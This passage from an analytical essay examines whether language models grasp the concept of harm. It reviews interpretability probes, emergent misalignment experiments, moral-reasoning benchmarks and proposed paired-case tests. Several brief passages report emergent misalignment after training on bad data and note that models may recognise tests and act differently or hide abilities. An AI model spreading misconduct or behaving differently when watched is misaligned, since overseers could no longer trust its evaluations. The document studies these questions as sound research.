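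Removing this set of directions from the activations throughout training on bad data cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set had no effect. Adding it to the untouched model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't isolate what makes misconduct spread. Nadaf did not reproduce the contrast between insecure and educational code in the model's answers. After training on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

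A single representation of bad conduct would explain why misconduct spreads from one topic to others. Nadaf's slightly different explanation is that training changes what sort of speaker the model imitates. An actor given a few of a villain's lines can improvise more, perhaps from a stereotype of what villains say, without being able to tell which of the villain's acts harm anyone. Praising a dictator in conversation, for example, is in character but may harm nobody. Emergent misalignment is therefore better evidence that models represent a bad character in general than that they represent harm. The two may be related, since reckless and cautious speakers differ partly in how much they worry about harming people.

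### What the labels leave open

In all of these studies, someone chose beforehand which examples to compare, and that choice can determine which direction the researchers find. In the two-activation network, suppose the first activation measures the distress a text describes and the second measures how much someone loses. The harmful examples, whose mean is (6, 3), might be burns and beatings. The classifier would then make the same two mistakes as the student. The secret theft, which involves little distress and a large loss, might produce (1, 6), which is closer to the harmless mean of (2, 2). The vaccination, with a screaming child and no loss, might produce (6, 1), which is closer to the harmful mean.

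A second researcher might include thefts among the harmful examples and vaccinations among the harmless ones. If the two means were (3, 6) and (3, 1), the direction would be (0, 5), which has no distress component, and the classifier would get both cases right. Both researchers are studying the same network, which contains information about distress and about loss, but each has given the name "harm" to a different mixture of them.

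Steering does not solve this problem. If a network identifies harm by distress, as the student does, adding a distress direction will make it classify harmless acts as harmful. The experiment would correctly identify part of the rule the network uses, but it would not show that the rule correctly identifies harm. Beckmann and Queloz describe the same difficulty with a probe for politicians, which may have learned to detect political topics or people in general unless the researchers chose their contrasting examples well.

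Zhao and colleagues took their harmful requests from safety tests and most of their harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two groups can differ in legality, tone and subject as well as in harm. Asking the model directly about harm narrows down what the direction could represent, but a direction for "suspicious" or "forbidden" might also change the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Zhao and colleagues cite research by Yeo and colleagues in which narrower harmfulness features often corresponded to dangerous trigger words. Their own direction did better than those features on XSTest, but this result rules out only trigger words as a proxy for harm.

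A harmful request is also different from a harm. Someone who asks how to poison a neighbour has not yet harmed anyone, and the request is harmful because of what might follow from answering it. A request to summarise a flood report is harmless, though the report describes a great deal of harm. A model could sort requests well without being able to judge, as the nurse does, what has happened to a child.

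The studies of moral categories come closer because they use descriptions of conduct. But their labels record which moral concern a text raises, and a text can raise a concern about care without making clear whether anyone was harmed. The categories also may not be the main way the model divides moral sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the 7-billion-weight model's activations for moral sentences without using labels, the groups hardly matched the six categories, scoring at most 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

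### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz offer a way to say how much such evidence amounts to. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and distinguish three tiers by what a model connects:

1. **Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it.
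2. **State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts, and can keep track of them as they change. Othello-GPT did this when it updated its representation of the board after each move.
3. **Principled understanding** connects many facts through a compact mechanism that generates them.

Their main example of the third tier is a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers on a loop of 113, where 55 + 71 = 126 wraps around to 13. At first it memorised its training sums and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. The researchers found that it had learned to treat each number as a rotation around a circle and to add two numbers by making one rotation after the other. It could output only the answers to sums, so it applied a general principle without being able to state it.

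The evidence about harm meets some of the criteria for the first tier. The direction that Zhao and colleagues found is shared by many differently worded requests, and it influences what the models write. But Beckmann and Queloz also expect a feature to be specific. The bridge feature activated most strongly only for that bridge, which showed that it didn't represent bridges or landmarks in general. None of these studies has shown that a harm direction is specific to harm rather than to danger, illegality or distress.

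The second tier requires a representation of harm that changes with the facts, for instance by weakening when a story reveals that the needle contained a vaccine. None of these studies tested for this. The third tier requires a compact mechanism that works out harm from other information, such as what a person gained and lost. The attention heads behind emergent misalignment are shared across topics and affect how the model behaves, but no one has shown that they produce its judgements about harm. Researchers could recognise the addition mechanism because they already knew how to add on a loop. Finding a mechanism that computed the counterfactual account of harm would be remarkable, but philosophers would still disagree about whether it computed harm.

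On this scheme, a model can have conceptual understanding without principled understanding, so the missing mechanism isn't evidence that it lacks the concept. There may also be no single mechanism to find. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel, some general and others close to memorised answers. Othello-GPT tracked the board, but it also used shortcuts, such as favouring edge squares late in the game. A model could likewise have a feature that represents harm well and still judge a particular case by an alarming word in it.

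## Tests that could show grasp of a concept

A model's verdicts and the directions inside it are both imperfect evidence that it grasps harm, because either may depend on something that merely tends to accompany harm. Haas and colleagues discuss the same difficulty in testing models' moral judgment in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They distinguish moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they start from Chomsky's distinction between a speaker's knowledge of her language and her use of that knowledge on a particular occasion.

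Competence in this sense is close to grasping the concept of harm, but it covers more than harm. A model might recognise every harm and still be bad at weighing harm against keeping a promise.

### The facsimile problem

The main obstacle, which Haas and colleagues call the *facsimile problem*, is that it is hard to tell whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. A model trained on thousands of discussions of runaway trolleys can write a good answer about trolleys without working anything out. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of these models guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the reasoning in it.

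Haas and colleagues recommend *adversarial* tests, which use cases where mere imitation of moral reasoning would fail. UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of a co-author's university, describes several kinds. One uses questions unlike any in the training data, such as one about artificial insemination that produces a very strange family tree. Another repeats a question in different words and formats, because models have sometimes given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. A third varies both morally relevant and irrelevant details of a case. For example, lying to your spouse is more acceptable if it protects a surprise party, but whether it happens on a Monday makes no difference.

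### What current evaluations find

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave 12 moral stories to six models and to people with no training in philosophy. Each model and person had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgment and say what else they would want to know. Nearly 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one in each pair. On stories from published research, no model did significantly worse than the human respondents at any of the five tasks.

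The researchers then prepared 12 new stories from unpublished material, removing morally loaded words and mixing in irrelevant details. This time three of the six models did worse than people at picking out the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. Its score implies that judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 41% of the time. The models still did about as well as people at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a judgment.

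The second set of stories was new, used more neutral words and contained more irrelevant detail, so the experiment can't show which change made the difference. The comparison also favoured the people somewhat, since the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each story but used the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than anyone else, perhaps because they are no better at this or because readers' votes are too imprecise to reveal a difference.

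*MOREBENCH* (2025) scores reasoning against written criteria instead of votes. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote and weighted 23,018 criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. A separate language model checked which criteria each tested model's written reasoning met. Across 14 models, the reasoning met an average of 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 47.9% of those about weighing considerations logically. (These averages are calculated from the results for individual models, and the paper's text gives somewhat lower ones.) The 81.1% is weak evidence that the models grasp harm, because a bland answer that recommends nothing also avoids harmful advice.

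Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion from the same dilemmas. They asked models to write the marking schemes, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the considerations in the human ones. When the same models discussed the dilemmas instead, their answers scored only 68% to 72%.

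Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) were also more optimistic in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. Their test, MORPH-1K, has 1,000 short moral cases. Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each case, first on its own and then with irrelevant material added, such as an emotional story about something else or an old chat. The researchers converted the features into vectors and measured how similar the lists were. The extra material often changed how many features a model listed, but the average similarity between lists for the same case with and without it stayed between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model.

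Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, found much less stability when models had to act. They gave nine models three simulated jobs, each leading to a choice between two defensible actions. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical plant detects a leak, but its instructions say to wait for legal review. The researchers wrote five versions of each situation that differed only in wording and ran each version 100 times. Rewording shifted one model's rate of choosing an action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine shifted by more than 50 points in at least one job.

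### Why the results conflict

Seth Lazar co-wrote the pessimistic 2025 study and both optimistic 2026 studies, so the conflicting results don't simply come from rival groups of researchers. Some of the difference may reflect progress in the models, since the 2025 study tested models such as GPT-4o and the 2026 studies tested their successors. But much of it comes from the tasks the models were given and how researchers scored them.

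Listing every consideration that could matter is different from deciding a case. A nurse writing a checklist for her ward might list twenty things but mention only three when explaining what she did for one patient, and nobody would fault her for leaving out the rest. Zhu and Lazar similarly point out that a model's open-ended answer can leave out a consideration the model could have named if asked.

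However, listing relevant considerations may be too easy a test. In Zhu and Lazar's comparison, a scheme by Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, captured 81.2% of the human considerations, although its discussions scored only 54.4%. Either small models can identify what matters nearly as well as the best ones, or a long list of sensible points will match most of what a philosopher writes about any dilemma. The models' schemes contained many points that the human ones lacked, but a large share were general advice about reasoning, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way. Under the heading of consequences, harm and benefit, the model and human schemes each had about 900 points that the other lacked.

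The wording of the criteria also affects the scores. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which a human criterion and a model's criterion covered much the same point. When they applied both to the same answers, the answers met 81.4% of the human criteria and 89.4% of the models'. The human versions often included extra requirements, such as that a solution be both suitable and humane. Zhu and Lazar then had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of human criteria that it judged too specific, and had a second model review the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

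That result shows how much scores depend on the marking scheme, but it doesn't establish which scheme is better. Less specific criteria are easier to meet, but the specific part may be what tests understanding. In the case of the stolen savings, anyone could meet the criterion "considers the effect on the child", but the student would miss "notices that the child loses something even if she never finds out". In a small check for MoReBench, experts' careful written analyses of 30 dilemmas averaged only 0.53 out of 1, so a model can fall well short of full marks without reasoning worse than a competent person.

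MORPH-1K has a different weakness, a low threshold. Suppose a model lists four features of a case, and someone then adds irrelevant material. The model's new list has close matches for three of the original features, each with a similarity of 0.9. An irrelevant feature has replaced the fourth, so the best match for the original is only 0.55. The average is (3 × 0.9 + 0.55) / 4 ≈ 0.81, well above the level for unrelated cases, yet the missing feature could be the one that made the act harmful. The researchers say that stability is necessary for moral sensitivity but not sufficient, since a model that always gave the same generic list would get a perfect score.

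A model can also list the same features each time and still change its verdict. The emotional stories in MORPH-1K came from *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), which reports that the stories changed models' verdicts. Models tended to call someone else's conduct wrong more often after an unpleasant story. They may have noticed the same features in both conditions but weighed them differently. In a close dilemma like the chemical leak, a slight change in weight can reverse the decision, so the 99-point shift doesn't show that models are equally erratic about clear cases.

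Together, these studies suggest that current models are good at saying what could matter in a case. They give much weaker evidence that these considerations decide the models' verdicts. Grasp of harm depends on whether they do, and the six kinds of test below are designed to check this. The examples are invented, but most of the methods come from existing research.

### New cases

In their survey *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found that 66 of 69 papers on models' moral competence used fixed sets of cases. Once public, these cases can end up in training data, and a model may then reproduce an answer from that data.

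A better test would describe a kind of loss that nobody has written about, rather than an old story with the names changed. For example, each household in a town might get a carved peg in autumn and exchange it for grain in winter. A man swaps his neighbour's peg for a copy that the granary won't accept, and the neighbour admires the carving and thanks him. Nothing in the description sounds alarming, and few texts mention pegs of this kind, but the nurse would see at once that the neighbour will go hungry.

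Testing a model on new cases bears most directly on Peacocke's argument, which starts from people's ability to judge unfamiliar cases rationally. It also helps show whether the model meets Evans's requirement that a thinker be able to combine the concept of harm with any other concept she has. If a model did well on published cases and badly on new ones, it would probably be relying on remembered cases and superficial similarities. On an exemplar view, it might still have a concept of harm, though a poor one.

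### Pairs that differ in one fact

Suppose a model classifies a case as harmful if it contains alarming words, such as "scream" or "knife". If this rule gives the right answer in 950 of 1,000 ordinary cases, the model scores 95%. A nurse who understands harm perfectly but makes a careless mistake in one case out of twenty would get the same score.

Pairs of cases that differ by one word can help separate a grasp of harm from a reaction to words associated with it. In one such pair, a nurse has two syringes, a vaccine on the left and a cleaning fluid on the right. A child screams and struggles in both versions, but she injects him from the left syringe in the first and the right syringe in the second. The changed word has nothing to do with harm, yet the first injection protects the child and the second poisons him.

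The same alarming words appear in both versions, so the word-based model gives both the same verdict, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Over 100 such pairs, it gets 100 of the 200 cases right but never both cases in a pair. Random guessing also gets half of the cases right on average, but it gets both right in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of pairs.

| Judge | Ordinary cases right | Cases right within pairs | Pairs with both right |
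|---|---|---|---|
| Goes by alarming words | 95% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Understands harm, slips at random in 5% of cases | 95% | 95% | about 90% |

Researchers should therefore score whole pairs, not single cases. Single-case scores can't distinguish a model that uses a proxy from one that guesses, and they overstate the performance of a model that uses a proxy only some of the time. A model that judged 60 pairs by the harm and 40 by the wording would get 60% of pairs right, but 80% of single cases.

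Researchers should swap the syringes' contents in half of the pairs, because if the cleaning fluid were always on the right, a model could pass by treating "right" as a bad sign. Other pairs should contain no alarming words. For example, an uncle quietly moves money between two accounts, and the versions differ only in which account belongs to his niece. Because a model might mix up the syringes, researchers should also ask it what the child received. A model that answers "cleaning fluid" and still calls the injection harmless has misapplied the concept of harm, but if it answers "the vaccine", its mistake is about the facts, like that of the cook with the poisonous mushroom.

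Part of an existing dataset called ETHICS has a similar form. It presents claims in groups of four slightly different versions, some reasonable and some not. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion led models to rate unreasonable versions above reasonable ones in 3% to 20% of these groups. Smaller models made more of these reversals.

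This test comes closest to Fodor's way of deciding what a symbol is locked to, because both versions in each pair include tears but only one includes harm. A score near zero would be strong evidence that some feature common to both versions controls the verdicts. It would count against grasp more than against possession, since on Burge's view someone can have a concept while badly misunderstanding it.

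### Changes that should make no difference

A model that labels everything harmful will give the same verdict however a case is worded, but it will get every pair wrong because it mislabels the harmless version. Stability is therefore informative only if the model can also distinguish the harmful version from the harmless one. The simplest way to test both is to word each version in several ways and count a pair as correct only if the model classifies every wording correctly.

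Some changes that ought to be trivial affect models' moral verdicts. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that small edits, such as mentioning that a conversation took place over breakfast, reversed 7% to 8% of verdicts on everyday conflicts. Changes of perspective, such as retelling a first-person story in the third person, reversed 21% to 27%. These reversals are harder to interpret, because a reader may reasonably be more suspicious of someone who tells his own side of a quarrel. Tests of harm should use facts that don't depend on who is telling the story.

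Researchers can also keep a fact the same and change how obvious it is. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026) asked models to make decisions about people whose demographic group was either stated or left for the model to infer. Harmful decisions were 4.4 percentage points more common when the model had to infer the group, and the difference remained when it inferred correctly. The models apparently treated people more fairly when an explicit label prompted them to. A model might likewise be more careful about harm when a case contains the word "victim" than when it has to work out that there is one.

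These tests help assess whether a model meets Davies's account of tacit knowledge, which requires a single mechanism to produce all verdicts of a given kind. If a model judged the same poisoning differently when it was described in different words, either different mechanisms would be handling the two descriptions or a shared mechanism would be responding to the wording. An occasional reversal in a borderline case would be much weaker evidence of either.

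### Planning and explanation

A nurse uses her knowledge of harm even when nobody asks her for a verdict. To test whether a model does the same, researchers can set it a task in which harm matters but nobody mentions it. Suppose a model has to plan the order in which one van will collect boxes from a flooded clinic on a hot day. The inventory lists a box of insulin, which spoils in the heat and which several patients need that evening. A good plan moves that box early. If the inventory listed the insulin as expired and due to be destroyed, there would be no reason to hurry.

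A model might fail because it plans badly, so researchers should also run a version in which the box contains something valuable but harmless to lose, such as ice cream. If the model saves the ice cream but not the insulin, that would suggest it can use its information about harm only to answer questions about harm. Stich and Evans would not count such an isolated state as a belief.

Libert and colleagues' experiment provides some encouraging evidence. In one job, an agent could recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended it 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial, but only 2% of the time when it would take half of her monthly pension. Across all the jobs and models, 22 of 27 sets of choices either stayed fairly constant or moved mostly in one direction as the stakes rose. The models may have been responding to large numbers rather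 than to what the customer would lose, but researchers could check this by repeating the test with a wealthy customer.

After a model has produced its plan, researchers can ask for its reasons and question them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* recommends using the *critical questions* that theorists of argument attach to each type of argument. For an argument from bad consequences, researchers could ask how likely the consequences are and whether something else would prevent them. The idea is that a copied argument should fail when someone challenges its individual steps. This test suits Sellars and Brandom's account. Since the model's stated reasons may play no part in its decisions, researchers should also change the facts it cites. If the model says it put the insulin first because patients needed it that evening, its plan should change when it is told that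 they have a spare supply.

### Response to correction

Researchers could test whether a model can defer as Burge's patient did to his doctor by correcting it on cases it misjudges. They would also need cases it judges correctly, in which someone objects for a bad reason, such as "I'm a doctor and vaccines always harm children."

The important measure is the difference between how often the model accepts good corrections and how often it accepts bad ones. A model that accepted 90% of good corrections and 85% of bad ones would mostly be giving way to pressure, while one that accepted 80% of the good and 10% of the bad would be showing some sensitivity to reasons. The researchers should then try related cases in the same conversation. If the model has learned from the secret theft case that people can lose something without noticing, it should also judge the forged peg case better.

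A model can also be too rigid. In another of Libert and colleagues' jobs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as an agent answering a customer's questions about a financial company's use of data. It kept giving specific details even after the legal team warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer said he would rather read the policy online. The model's commitment to openness was stable, but it was insensitive to facts that removed the reason for being open.

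If a model accepted everyone's corrections or ignored them all, that would be evidence against deference. The model could still have a concept of harm on accounts such as Fodor's, which don't require deference.

### Intervening inside the model

Steering experiments have shown that directions for harmfulness can affect several kinds of answer, but they have not shown that these directions are specific to harm. The pairs offer a better way to look for a direction that is, because the two syringe stories involve the same distress, the same needle and nearly the same words. Researchers could find the difference in activations between the two versions, then test it on other pairs about theft, libel and neglect. If this direction is specific to harm, changing the activations along it should reverse the verdict, the plan and the explanation, but have much less effect on judgments of whether an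 act is illegal or frightening.

It is important to test components on different pairs from those used to choose them. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) used 73 moral pairs, such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save face, to find components that respond to moral differences. The paper warns that every estimate is inflated because the researchers used the same pairs to choose the components and to measure their effects. They also added pairs about prudence, etiquette, beauty and belief, to see whether the components responded to morality or to norms in general. This is the right kind of control, but the two versions in each of these pairs differed by 7.7 tokens on average, compared with 4.2 for the moral pairs. A component could therefore respond differently to the two groups because of how much the wording changed.

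Success would support the claim that the model has the causal common factor for harm that Davies requires, and would be a first step towards finding the implicit conception that Peacocke's argument needs. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might have several mechanisms that do the same job, or the researchers might have looked in the wrong place. If particularists are right, a model could also judge harm well without anything that resembles a principle. If a model passed the other five tests and failed this one, that would be at least as much reason to doubt Peacocke's account as to doubt that the model has the concept.

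### Contamination, recognised tests and missing answers

New test cases can end up in a model's training data. MoReBench keeps half of its dilemmas private for this reason, but even private cases reach a developer's servers when researchers test a model there. It is safer to publish the method and write new cases for each round of testing. Pairs are easy to produce this way because one template can generate thousands of them. But a model can also become familiar with the template, and after enough training on stories with two syringes, it might learn to solve them without getting any better at recognising theft.

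A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This matters less for testing its grasp of a concept than for testing its motives. Knowing that a story is a test doesn't reveal which syringe is harmful, so a model that gets the pairs right must be able to tell. Its success would show what it can do when it recognises a test, which may be more than it does in ordinary use. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model could in principle hide an ability. Researchers can reduce both problems by placing the cases inside ordinary work, such as summarising a ward's notes, and checking whether the results match those from an obvious test. They should also show the two versions of a pair in separate conversations, so that the model can't work out the answer by comparing them.

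A more lasting problem is that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Snoswell and colleagues found that 75% of the papers they surveyed nonetheless compared models with some "ground truth". For harm, the scored pairs should come from cases on which competent people agree, such as the poisoned child. This limits the test, because a model could pass it and still have no sensible view about Batman's golf clubs.

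Hard cases can still be useful if researchers look at how a model's answers fit together. They could compare its answers about harming someone with its answers about affecting her adversely, which should match if Johansson and Risberg are right. A model that answered confidently that Batman harmed Robin, but could not answer whether Batman had affected Robin adversely, would be using at least one of these notions strangely. Researchers could also test whether the model can identify a case as disputed and explain what the disagreement is about, such as whether Robin was entitled to expect the clubs.

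Libert and colleagues measure how consistent a model's choices are, so they don't need correct answers. But they also penalise a model for choosing each option about half of the time, which may be unfair when the reasons for each are balanced. A person who tossed a coin to decide about the golf clubs could still know what harm is, provided she never needed to toss one to decide about the syringes.
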